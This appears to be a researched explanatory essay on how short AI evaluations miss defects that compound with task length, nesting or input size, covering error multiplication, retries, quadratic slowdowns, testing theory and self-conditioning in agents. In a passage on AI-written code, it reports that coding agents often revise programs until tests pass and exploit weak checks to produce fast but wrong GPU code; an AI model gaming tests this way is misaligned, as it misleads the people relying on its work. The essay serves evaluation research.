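# Why evaluations of AI output miss failures that only compound at scale

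## How a small defect becomes a large failure

People who build or buy AI systems rely on tests to judge the software, project plans and edited documents these systems produce. In most of these tests, a model does a small task, such as writing a short function, answering a question or changing one file, and a program or, less often, a person marks the result. Such tests can easily miss a *compounding defect*, which is a flaw whose effect is small in a small case but grows disproportionately as length, size or nesting increases. For example, a program that sorts a hundred names instantly may need hours to sort a million, and an AI assistant that gets nearly every step right may still fail nearly every long task.

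### Evaluations and why their cases are short

An evaluation of AI output runs a system on a set of cases, scores the results and usually reports a pass rate, which is the share of cases the system got right. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, each task is a real problem report from a Python project. The grader runs the project's own tests, and a solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. A correct fix that is very slow on large inputs will normally pass too, unless one of those tests uses a large input.

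The simplest evaluations test one response to one prompt. An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code or editing files. Testing one is more elaborate, because the tester has to supply tools and a working environment, let the agent act over many turns, and then inspect the results. Anthropic warns that mistakes in this setting "can propagate and compound".

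The most obvious reason to keep test cases short is money. Companies charge for their models by the amount of text read and written, and long agent tasks use a lot of it. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one public comparison of agents at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs. The average is under two dollars a run, but costs vary widely. A single pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost up to $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation. Running everything eight times to get statistically credible figures would raise the $40,000 to roughly $320,000. On question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers have cut computing 100- to 200-fold by dropping most of the questions, while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. The comparable saving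 for agent benchmarks is 2- to 3.5-fold, because each remaining case is still long.

A tester also needs to know what a right answer looks like. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task, a known working output that passes all the graders, to prove the task is solvable. Writing one takes minutes for a ten-line function, but a month if the task is a month's work on a large program.

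Developers want to run an evaluation after every change, so scoring has to be quick. Anthropic's guide describes grading by code as fast, cheap and reproducible, and grading by human experts as the gold standard but slow and expensive. Grading by code suits short outputs with one right answer. The guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is sensible for catching large effects early, and adds that mature agents may need bigger and harder sets. However, a set of simple tasks holds constant the quantities that a compounding defect depends on.

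Two of these quantities are the size of the input and *depth*, the number of steps or nested parts in a task or output that depend on one another. Fifty separate sums have a depth of one, but a running total of fifty numbers has a depth of fifty because each addition starts from the previous result. Depth comes from *composition*, which means joining parts so that one part's output becomes another's input. A pass rate over separate short cases measures the parts, but the whole can become far worse than the parts in at least four ways.

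### Errors over many steps

Suppose that a task takes 100 steps, that a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and that one wrong step spoils the result. The chance of finishing correctly is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model's *per-step accuracy* is the probability that it carries out a single step correctly, and small differences in it can become large differences over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, errors are independent, and any error makes the task fail. A model with 99% per-step accuracy completes the task about 37% of the time, while a model with 99.9% completes it about 90% of the time. A short test can hardly tell the two models apart. On 100 one-step questions, the weaker model makes one error on average and the stronger model most likely makes none. The weaker model also has a 37% chance of a perfect score, since that again requires 100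 correct steps.

The calculation rests on two assumptions, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state openly: accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and the model never corrects itself. Neither holds exactly for real models, and the paper uses the sum as an illustration, from which it also derives the length of task that a model can finish at a given success rate. Its experiment needs no such assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. (These models had to answer at once, with no written working. Models that reason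 first got much further.)

### Overhead at every level of nesting

Large programs consist of layers, in which one piece of software calls on another, which calls on a third. If each layer multiplies all the work beneath it by some needless factor, the factors multiply each other. With a factor of 4 at each of 8 levels:

4⁸ = 65,536

A test of one layer alone shows a factor of 4, which a busy developer might well let through.

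Operators of large websites know this problem from retries. When a request to a server fails, the software that sent it commonly tries again. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large services, describes three layers of software above a database, each of which makes up to four attempts. If the database is overloaded and returns errors, every attempt at the top sets off four in the layer below, and each of those sets off four more. One user action can then produce 64 attempts (4³) on the already overloaded database. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives an example with five layers and three tries each, which multiplies the load by 243.

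The defect is invisible when nothing fails, because the first attempt succeeds at every layer and the database receives one request. To see it, a tester needs all the layers in place and a fault at the bottom, and a test of a single component has neither. For most operations that use few resources, AWS recommends retrying at only one layer, which reduces the exponent to one.

### A changed growth rate

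"Slow" and "fast" can refer to two different aspects of a program's speed. A *constant factor* is a slowdown that multiplies the running time by the same number at every input size, so a constant factor of 3 makes a program take three times as long whether it processes ten names or ten million. The *growth rate* is how running time, or another cost, rises with the size of the input, which programmers call n. Running time grows in proportion to n if the program looks at each item once, and in proportion to n squared if it compares every item with every other.

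At n = 100: 10,000 steps against 100

At n = 100,000: 10,000,000,000 steps against 100,000

The n-squared program takes 100 times as long as the other program on the small input and 100,000 times as long on the large one. On a machine that performs ten million steps a second, it handles the small input in a thousandth of a second, so nobody notices a problem. On the large input, it takes about 17 minutes, while the other program takes a hundredth of a second.

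A defect of this kind remained in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of software, for about fifteen years. In 2009 a contributor added a function that removed duplicates from a list of references (labels that mark branches and versions of a project) by comparing every reference with every other. By the time GitLab (2025), a company that hosts software projects, traced its slow backups to this function, its largest repositories held millions of references and a backup of its own code took 48 hours. GitLab replaced the comparisons with a lookup table, which cut the time to 41 minutes. In a benchmark with 100,000 references, the same fix made the command about 6 times faster, whereas the full backup became about 70 times faster. The two measurements are not exactly comparable, but one would expect the improvement to grow with the input if the growth rate was at fault. GitLab's post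 loosely calls the rise in processing time exponential, but it is quadratic, so doubling the references quadruples the comparisons. The load from nested retries does grow exponentially, because each added layer multiplies it again.

Engineers have long complained about this. Coding Horror's *Everything Is Fast For Small n* recalls a sorting routine from about 2002 that worked well on test data but took more than five seconds to sort a hundred items on users' machines. Since 100 squared is only 10,000, a large constant factor must have caused much of that delay. Sentry's *Next Halloween I'm dressing as O(n^2)* cites a remark by Bruce Dawson, a specialist in Windows performance, that n-squared code is the sweet spot of bad scaling because it is fast enough to reach production and slow enough to bring systems down once it is there. Code that scaled much worse would probably have failed in testing.

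### Damage that stays in the work

An AI system that edits the same document many times starts each edit from whatever the previous one left. If every edit makes the work 2% worse than it was, then 50 edits make it worse by a factor of

1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7

Fifty separate additions of 2% would only double the damage. Any further damage arises because later edits build on material that is already faulty. Each edit may look acceptable on its own, and a test that scores one edit will show a loss of only 2%.

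*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors accumulate when a model edits a document repeatedly. People who delegate this work may lack the time or expertise to check it, the paper notes. Its benchmark covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers to music notation. In each round, a model makes an edit and then reverses it in a fresh session. A perfect model would restore the original document, so the tester can compare the result with the original and needs no reference answers. After 20 interactions, the strongest models tested had lost about 25% of the content on average. Two other models, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, scored almost the same after two interactions (91.5 and 91.1 out of 100) but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20, so a tester who stopped at two would have missed the difference between them.

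The steady 2% is a simplification, though. Laban and colleagues found near-perfect rounds interrupted by a few very bad ones, and rounds that lost at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. That damage carries over into later edits.

### Repetition alone does not compound

It is tempting to conclude that any small slowdown becomes a huge one if a program repeats it often enough. That is a mistake. A loop is a stretch of a program that the computer runs again and again. If one pass through the loop takes 4 seconds where it should take 1, ten passes take 40 seconds where they should take 10, and the ratio is the same for any number of passes N:

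(4 × N) / (1 × N) = 4

If each iteration of a program takes 4 times as long, the whole program is 4 times slower however many iterations it runs, and a small test measures that correctly. More iterations do add seconds to the wait, which may matter a good deal to the person waiting. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) attributes a 158,000-fold slowdown in code from an AI-written C compiler largely to a fourfold overhead "combined over a billion iterations". This cannot be right, because the fast and slow versions both run the billion iterations, so that number cancels out when one running time is divided by the other.

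Nesting alone does not compound a slowdown. If a step that is 4 times slower runs inside eight nested loops, the total is still 4 times slower. The slowdown reaches 65,536 times only if each level multiplies the work done by the level below it, as the retries do. Errors also compound only when steps depend on each other. A model with 99% per-step accuracy will get about 99 of 100 unrelated one-step jobs right. If the same 100 steps are chained into one job, the chance of a good result is 37%.

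Whether a job grows through larger inputs or more inputs can affect which method is best. John D. Cook's *Fancy algorithms are slow when n is small* (2012) describes two hypothetical sorting methods, a simple one that is faster on lists of fewer than 50 items and a fancy one that is faster on longer lists. The fancy method is better if the lists get longer, but the simple one is still better if the work grows to a billion lists of 40 items each. A tester who knows that the real work looks like this loses little by timing the methods on lists of 40.

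How testers should handle compounding defects is disputed. One view is that small tests suffice if they are well chosen. Another is that the problem lies in the number of steps, because errors multiply across them. A third, familiar from the study of program speed, is that small inputs hide growth rates, so testers have to vary the input size and measure how resource use changes. Research on long editing sessions supports the view that damage builds up in the work itself, where testing a single edit cannot find it. Others hold that large outputs must be checked in full rather than sampled, because one unchecked bad part can ruin the whole.

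## The view that small tests are enough if they are well chosen

Programmers have good reason to trust small tests, because many of the bugs they meet turn up on small inputs, and a small failing case is easier to understand and fix than a large one. In the serious version of this view, testers run every case up to some small size, or every combination of a few settings, rather than a handful of convenient examples.

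### The small-scope hypothesis

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, created Alloy, a language for describing software designs in logic. The designer states a property the design should have, and a program searches for a case that violates it. No algorithm can settle all such questions for cases of every size, so the designer sets a *scope*, which limits how many objects of each kind a case may contain. With a scope of 5, the search covers every case with at most five servers, five messages and so on. A single relation among five objects can take 2²⁵ values, or about 34 million, and a design with five such relations has about 10³⁷ possible states. Alloy uses a logic solver, which can usually rule out most of these states without checking them one by one.

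Jackson's *small-scope hypothesis* is that most flaws show up in at least one small case. Jackson reasons in the book *Software Abstractions* that flaws arise from "some shape being handled incorrectly", and that a shape found in large structures will usually occur in small ones too. If a routine mishandles a tree node with only one child, a tree of two nodes can expose the mistake just as a tree of a million can.

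This is a claim about most flaws, so only experience can support it. *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, 2003) tested it on ten data structures written in Java, including search trees, heaps and linked lists. One tool generated every legal structure up to a given size. Another planted faults by making 205 to 297 altered copies of each program, called mutants, with small edits such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal", or a right branch with a left one. A test caught a mutant if the mutant's result differed from the original's.

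Tests on structures of at most seven elements (at most five for three of the programs) caught between 92% and 99.6% of the mutants in eight of the ten programs, and about 89% and 90% in the other two. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could catch them. For one of the two lower-scoring programs, all the surviving mutants that the researchers inspected were of this kind. For the other, the researchers could not be sure, but the survivors also passed every test with eight elements. For the search tree, the tool generated the 41,300 inputs for size seven in less than ten seconds.

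One of the search-tree mutants shows why the test trees have to be small but not tiny. The original program walks down a branch in a loop, moving one node further each time. In the mutant, each pass starts again from the same node. The two programs behave identically on trees of up to four nodes, because the loop runs at most once. With five nodes the loop can run twice, and the mutant then never stops. Trees of up to four nodes already ran every line of the removal routine, so a tester who measured only how much of the code had run would have stopped too early.

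Marinov and colleagues also asked whether a tester who can run only a fixed number of cases should choose all the smaller ones or a random sample that includes larger ones. They compared every case up to one size with a random sample of the same number of cases from the next size up. The complete set of smaller cases caught more mutants in five programs, the random sample caught more in two, and they tied in the other three. This is the best evidence for the view that completeness can matter more than size.

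The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about compounding defects. First, in five of the ten programs, the last increase in size still caught new mutants, so the count had not levelled off. Second, a mutant failed for slowness only if it took longer than ten times the original's running time plus one second, and on a tree of seven nodes almost any slowdown fits within a second.

### How many conditions a fault needs

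A case can be small in size or in the number of conditions that must coincide before a fault causes a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted these conditions in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

They analysed 329 error reports from a large data-management system at NASA and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. Across all the software they reviewed, the maximum was between four and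 six. NIST's *Our Research Program*, from the US standards institute where Kuhn works, puts the limit at six across thousands of failure reports.

If that limit holds, a tester can replace an impossible task with a feasible one. A device with 20 settings and 10 values for each has 10²⁰ combinations. Suppose that no fault needs more than four conditions. There are 4,845 ways to choose four settings out of 20, and each choice has 10⁴ combinations of values:

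4,845 × 10,000 = 48,450,000

Every test fixes all 20 settings at once, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations. Covering them all would take at least 10,000 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice. *From Verification to Herding* (2026) makes a related argument about software in general, that testing can become very simple when only a few key assumptions matter. These assumptions include design choices and outside conditions such as network traffic.

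However, a fault that needs few conditions may still need a large input. Kuhn and colleagues list the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket among failures that needed very few conditions, because it took only one, a horizontal velocity greater than that of its predecessor, Ariane 4. No combination of Ariane 4 velocities would have revealed the fault. Similarly, "the list has more than a million entries" is a single condition. Testers who use this method sort the possible values of each setting into classes and test one value from each, so they find such a fault only if they think to make "very long" a separate class.

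Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. One study they cite examined an early autonomous planner that NASA used to plan operations on its Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Tests of all pairs of input values found over 80% of the bugs in two categories of planning error, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

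### A small check of AI-written programs

The evidence so far comes from people's mistakes and from planted faults. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examined 6,988 programs that AI agents had written to speed up calculations on graphics processors. Each had passed the usual test, which compares the fast program's outputs with those of a trusted slow one on the same random inputs. At least 600, or 8.6%, were wrong.

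One program should have added up a column of 64 numbers, but its loop ended one step early, so it added only half of them. With random inputs, both the full sum and the half sum were strongly negative, and the next operation turned every strongly negative number into almost zero. Over 400,000 sampled output values, the program's output never differed from the correct output by more than 0.0005, and the test allowed differences of up to 0.01, so more random tests of this kind would have done little to reveal the error.

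Biberstein and colleagues picked a single position in the output and used a logic solver to check whether any input could make the two programs disagree there. Of the 600 bugs, 374 broke the rules for programming the processor, for example by having two threads use the same memory at once, and their tool found these before it reached this stage. The other 226 were wrong calculations, and checking the first position revealed 218 of them. A tiny part of the output was enough, provided the check covered every possible value of the input.

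The figure of 218 out of 226 probably overstates the method's success somewhat, because it counts only bugs that the method found. The method would usually miss a bug confined to one position among millions. The rarest bug it found affected about one position in a thousand, and the search reached it only after 1,289 positions. Each check also covers all input values but only one input size, because the programs are built for inputs of a fixed shape. The result therefore supports the view's claim about choosing tests well, but doesn't show what happens when the input grows.

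### When small cases prove the rest

For some systems, mathematicians can replace "most faults" with "all faults" by proving that a *cutoff* exists. If the system is correct at every size up to the cutoff, it is correct at every size. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* sketches a result of this type for some Alloy formulas, giving a threshold scope beyond which no new counterexample can appear.

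Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved the classic cutoff theorem in 1995, for rings of identical processes. Each process is a small program with a finite number of internal states. The processes pass a token round the ring in one direction, and some actions are open only to the process that holds it. Such rings are a common way to make computers take turns, for example so that no two of them write to the same file at once. Namjoshi (1998), in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*, gives the cutoffs, which depend on how many processes the desired property mentions:

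| Property concerns | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| each process alone | every process that asks for a turn gets one | 2 |
| each process and its neighbour | two neighbours never eat at the same time | 3 |
| any two processes | no two processes write at the same time | 4 |
| a neighbouring pair and any third process | turns follow the order of the ring | 5 |

The numbers come from the way the proof shrinks a large ring to a small one. Take a property of any two processes in a ring of a thousand. Because the ring is symmetrical, the tester can start from any process and call it process 0. The other process may be directly after it, directly before it, or further round with processes in both gaps. From outside, a row of 300 unwatched processes behaves like one unwatched process, because both take the token, keep it for a while and pass it on. The tester can therefore shrink each gap to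 a single process. The two watched processes and one in each gap make a ring of four, which contains all three arrangements.

Emerson and Namjoshi allow only properties that do not count steps, since the number of steps before the token returns depends on the size of the ring. Checking a ring of four can prove that every process eventually gets its turn in a ring of a million, but not that the turn will come within an acceptable time.

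The theorem also requires that the token carry no information. If it carries even one bit, no algorithm can decide in general whether rings of all sizes are correct. This is roughly because such a ring can work as a computer, with each process serving as a memory cell. A larger ring has more memory, so it may finish a calculation that no smaller ring could.

Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, extended the positive results to other layouts. For properties that mention k processes, the cutoff is 2k in a ring, and k + 1 if every process is linked to every other or all connect through one centre. They also found that a small change can remove a cutoff. If processes can choose the direction in which they send the token, no method works for all layouts. Even where a cutoff exists, there may be no way to calculate it.

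*Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) showed that no general method can determine whether a family of systems is correct at every size. Any computer program can be turned into a family in which the system of size n runs the program for n steps and fails if the program finishes within those steps. Each system is finite and easy to check, but the whole family is correct only if the program never finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. If the program finishes after ten billion steps, every size below ten billion passes and every size from there on fails.

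### How long the tests must be

A cutoff theorem requires the tester to know how the system works inside, but often the tester can only supply inputs and watch outputs. *Conformance testing* covers this case, and its main result gives the exact assumptions the tester has to make.

The theory describes both the specification and the implementation as finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each input makes it produce an output and move to a next state. A turnstile is a simple example. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. Suppose that the specification has n states, none of them redundant, and that the tester can reset the implementation to its starting state. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 showed that if the implementation has at most m states, where m is at least n, a finite set of tests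 can prove it correct. Each test consists of three stretches of input:

1. inputs that lead to some state of the specification, followed by one more input to try out a transition from there (at most n inputs in all)
2. any sequence of up to m − n further inputs, to bring out states that the implementation has and the specification lacks
3. inputs whose outputs distinguish the state that the machine should now be in from the others (at most n − 1)

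The longest test therefore has at most

n + (m − n) + (n − 1) = m + n − 1

inputs. The length grows slowly, by one input for each extra hidden state. The number of tests is another matter, because the tester has to try every possible sequence in the second stretch. With k different inputs to choose from, there are

1 + k + k² + … + k^(m−n)

such sequences, so each extra state multiplies the work by about k. For the turnstile, if the implementation has no extra states, five tests of at most three inputs suffice. With ten extra states, the method needs up to 10,235 tests of at most 13 inputs. With thirty it needs up to about 10.7 billion, though none is longer than 33 inputs.

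### A counter that fails on the eighth input

Suppose a device has one button and should output "ok" at every press. A correct device needs only one state, so n = 1. The faulty device has a counter that starts at 0. Each press outputs "ok" and adds one to the counter until it reaches 7. The next press outputs "error" and resets the counter to 0.

| Press | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
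| Counter before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Output | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | error |

The device passes every test of seven presses or fewer. A tester could run a thousand tests of seven presses each, resetting the device in between, and would see "ok" 7,000 times. This 100% pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because every test repeats the same case. Testers reset the device so that one test cannot affect the next, but the reset also hides the fault. Without it, the second test would have failed on its first press.

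The counter has eight possible values, so the device has eight states and m = 8. The formula gives a longest test of 8 + 1 − 1 = 8 presses, and with only one button a single test of that length is enough. A tester who assumed at most seven states would have stopped at seven presses, and the outputs up to that point would not have shown that the assumption was wrong. The bound on m has to come from another source, such as the design documents or the code.

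The counter takes only three bits of memory. With 32 bits, the first failure would come at press 4,294,967,296.

The device could instead have ten buttons and fail only after one particular sequence of eight presses, like a combination lock. A wrong press erases the progress made so far. This version also has eight states, but there are 10⁸ possible combinations, and a tester must try them all to be certain. That takes at least 100 million presses however the tester arranges them, so no testing method can avoid the exponential growth.

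Someone who can change the code can save a lot of work by lowering the limit. If a program has a buffer with 10,000 places and mishandles the case where it is full, a test must fill the buffer to expose the fault. But the tester can rebuild the program with a buffer of three places and find the fault in a few steps. Programmers often do this with memory limits and table sizes. It works if they know the limit exists and if the program still runs with a small value.

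### Whether the assumptions hold for AI systems

Small tests can replace large ones if three things are true. The system's hidden state must be small, or at least have a known bound. Its structure must be uniform, so that a large case contains only more of what small cases contain. And the faults that matter must be wrong results, not excessive resource use.

Code written by an AI system often meets the first two conditions about as well as code written by a person. A function that keeps no state between calls and treats every item in a list alike is a good candidate for exhaustive small tests. A reviewer can look for the exceptions, such as caches, counters, buffers and routines that switch to a different method above a certain size, and lower their limits so that small tests reach them. The third condition fails for any program that gives correct answers too slowly. Git's function for removing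 duplicates, for example, returned the right list at every size, so tests that checked only its output would have missed the slowness. Running time needs separate tests.

Figures on how many faults small tests catch in ordinary code may be too optimistic for code that an AI agent has revised to pass those tests. The programmers behind the NASA reports and the medical recalls made their mistakes by accident, but a coding agent often revises its program until the tests pass. This removes the faults that the tests can detect and leaves the others. Biberstein and colleagues note that agents optimising programs for graphics processors frequently exploit weak checks and so produce code that is fast and wrong. Tests that the agent has not seen would reduce this problem.

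An agent at work is much further from meeting the theory's assumptions. Its hidden state includes its context, the text the model reads at each step, which usually grows as the agent adds its actions and their results. If each of 100 steps can leave one of two notes in the context, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰. With that many states, the conformance bound is of no practical use. The theory also assumes that the same input in the same state always gives the same output, but many agents choose their words partly at random.

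Emerson and Namjoshi's theorem about identical processes taking turns in a ring does not extend to an agent, even though the same model carries out every step. The theorem fails if the token passed between processes carries even one bit of information, and an agent passes its whole transcript from each step to the next. Success in short runs therefore does not guarantee success in long ones. Long runs have to be measured, and the results so far are discouraging. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, every turn is the same small job, yet models that began almost perfectly soon failed most of the time. One suspected cause is that models make more errors once their own errors are in the context, which a one-step test from a clean start cannot reveal.

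Testers can make small tests more useful by changing where the tests start. Some agents periodically replace their transcript with a short summary and continue from that. A tester can collect summaries from late in long runs and start short tests from them, or force the agent to summarise after five steps instead of five hundred. Either way, a short test can reach states that would otherwise appear only after hours of work, though the tester still needs some long runs to learn what those states look like.

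## The view that errors multiply with the number of steps

On this view, an agent can fail a long task just because it has a small chance of error at every step, even if it has no hidden fault that a small test could find.

### LeCun's argument

The calculation that gave 37% for 100 steps has a general form. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p and nobody repairs an error, the whole task succeeds with probability

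p × p × … × p = pⁿ

The best-known pessimistic use of this formula comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In March 2023, at NYU's debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, LeCun argued that language models are doomed because they write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. On a later slide, LeCun (2024) calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

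If e, the chance of an error at each token, were 1%, half of all answers would go wrong within 69 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Models now write correct programs many times that length, so either e is far smaller or the formula describes them badly. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors in real systems occur at a constant rate, are independent of each other and are never corrected.

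*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) challenges the assumption that every token has the same error rate, arguing that a few key tokens, on which the rest of the answer depends, carry most of the risk. If 20 key tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and the others each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the whole answer is right about 81% of the time. With a 1% error rate for every token, it would almost never be right. This weakens the argument for exponential decay only if key tokens become rarer as answers get longer. If their number grows in proportion to length, the chance of success still falls exponentially, but more slowly.

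### From accuracy to task length

LeCun's formula also gives the length of task that a model can manage. Call H the number of steps at which the success rate falls to some level s. Then

pᴴ = s, so H × ln(p) = ln(s), and H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the per-step error rate. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is therefore about 0.69 divided by its error rate, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can do tasks ten times as long.

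| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Chance of a perfect score on 100 one-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 99% |

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the manageable length by ten, even though a gain of less than one point on a benchmark of short questions might suggest that progress is slowing. In the table, the manageable length also depends heavily on the reliability the user needs. If a model can complete tasks of 693 steps half the time, a buyer who needs it to succeed nine times out of ten should plan for about 105 steps.

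### What a perfect score proves

A little more arithmetic shows how long a test would have to be to separate these models. A model with error rate q answers n one-step questions without a mistake with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a tester can rule out any q for which this probability is below 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, setting

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

gives q ≈ 3/n. After 100 correct answers out of 100, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, and a model with that rate completes a task of 23 steps only half the time.

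Suppose a tester wants to show that a model can finish tasks of 1,000 steps at least half the time. Its error rate per step must be below 0.07%, and showing this takes about 4,300 one-step questions without a mistake. Five successful runs of the full 1,000 steps would show the same thing, because a model that succeeds less than half the time has less than a 1 in 32 chance of five successes in a row. One-step questions are easier to mark and can run side by side, but they save few steps even if every assumption behind pⁿ holds. If an assumption fails, only the full runs still measure how often the model finishes the task.

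### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester can get past the 3/n limit by getting more information from each case than a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for separate uses of a model, where the same multiplication applies. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will hardly ever appear in a test of a thousand, but a service that answers billions will produce it regularly.

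For each test query, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would show some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They did this either from the probabilities the model assigned to particular words or by sampling many replies to the same query. Then they used the ten riskiest queries to extrapolate how the highest probability would rise with more queries. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries triggers the behaviour once in 10⁸ replies and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10⁴, the exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps halving at that rate, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will trigger the behaviour once in 100 replies, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in ten.

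When the method used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk in a set of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a tester who only counted failures would often have had none to extrapolate from.

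Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and drew their test queries from the same source as the later ones. For long tasks, matching the source is harder than staying within that range, because step 500 starts from whatever the previous 499 steps produced, and a set of short cases contains no similar starting point. The method therefore suits a million separate short jobs much better than one job of a million steps.

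### How one mistake leads to more

Researchers in imitation learning met this problem before today's language models. They train a program on recordings of an expert, for example someone driving a car. The expert stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from the edge. If the program drifts to the edge, it is likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

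The square comes from a simple sum. Suppose the program errs with a small probability ε at each step while it is still in familiar situations and, in the worst case, errs at every step after its first mistake. A first mistake at step 1 of a task with T steps spoils T steps, a first mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. As long as a mistake is unlikely over the whole task, the expected number of bad steps is roughly

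ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT² / 2

With ε at one in 10,000, this gives about half a bad step in a task of 100 steps and two in a task of 200. If the errors were independent, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.02. Ross and Bagnell reduced the problem by gradually moving control from the expert to the program during training, so that the program also learned from situations its own mistakes had caused. Test cases taken only from an expert's clean work leave out those situations, as the recordings did.

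### The running-total experiment

Sinha and colleagues found a related effect in language models. In their running-total task, the dictionary gives a model all the knowledge it needs and the sequence of words gives it the plan, so failures must come from carrying out the steps. The models were almost perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers when the researchers tested each skill separately. Their accuracy fell when they had to keep a total at the same time.

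The near-perfect accuracy at the first turn is less impressive than it sounds, because the total starts at zero and a model only has to repeat the number it looked up. It doesn't have to add to an earlier result until the second turn. A one-step test of this task would therefore have left out the operation that later went wrong. A model with a constant 99% accuracy at each turn would have lasted about 69 turns before its overall accuracy fell below 50%, while Qwen3-32B lasted fewer than 15.

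To see why accuracy falls, the researchers changed a chosen share of the model's earlier answers to wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Some models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the record of earlier answers was entirely correct, which suggests that the length of the text is one cause. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the record. They call this effect, in which a model makes more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context, *self-conditioning*. One plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and more mistakes are likely to follow a record full of them.

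Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but even they got worse as the share of errors in it rose. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) supports the finding for long written answers. It varied how much of a model's earlier answer was correct and found a strong effect on the accuracy of what followed. Length had a separate, weaker effect.

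*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for the effect. If a step with a clean history fails with probability q, and each earlier error adds c to the chance of failure at every later step, then step t fails with probability of about

q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

If q is 0.1% and c is 5 percentage points, the chance of an error at step 100 is about 12.5%. Nobody has fitted the formula to data, so it only illustrates how quickly such an effect could build up.

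However, self-conditioning cannot explain why a model fails a task that a single error ruins, because the history contains no errors to condition on until the first one occurs. The early collapse of Qwen3-32B must therefore have other causes, such as the longer text or the harder sums after the first turn. Self-conditioning matters most in tasks that can survive a few mistakes, because it turns a few into many and makes repair harder. Sinha and colleagues reviewed records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks by hand and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, typically with an agent repeating an earlier mistake. On such tasks, however, it is often debatable whether a given step was wrong.

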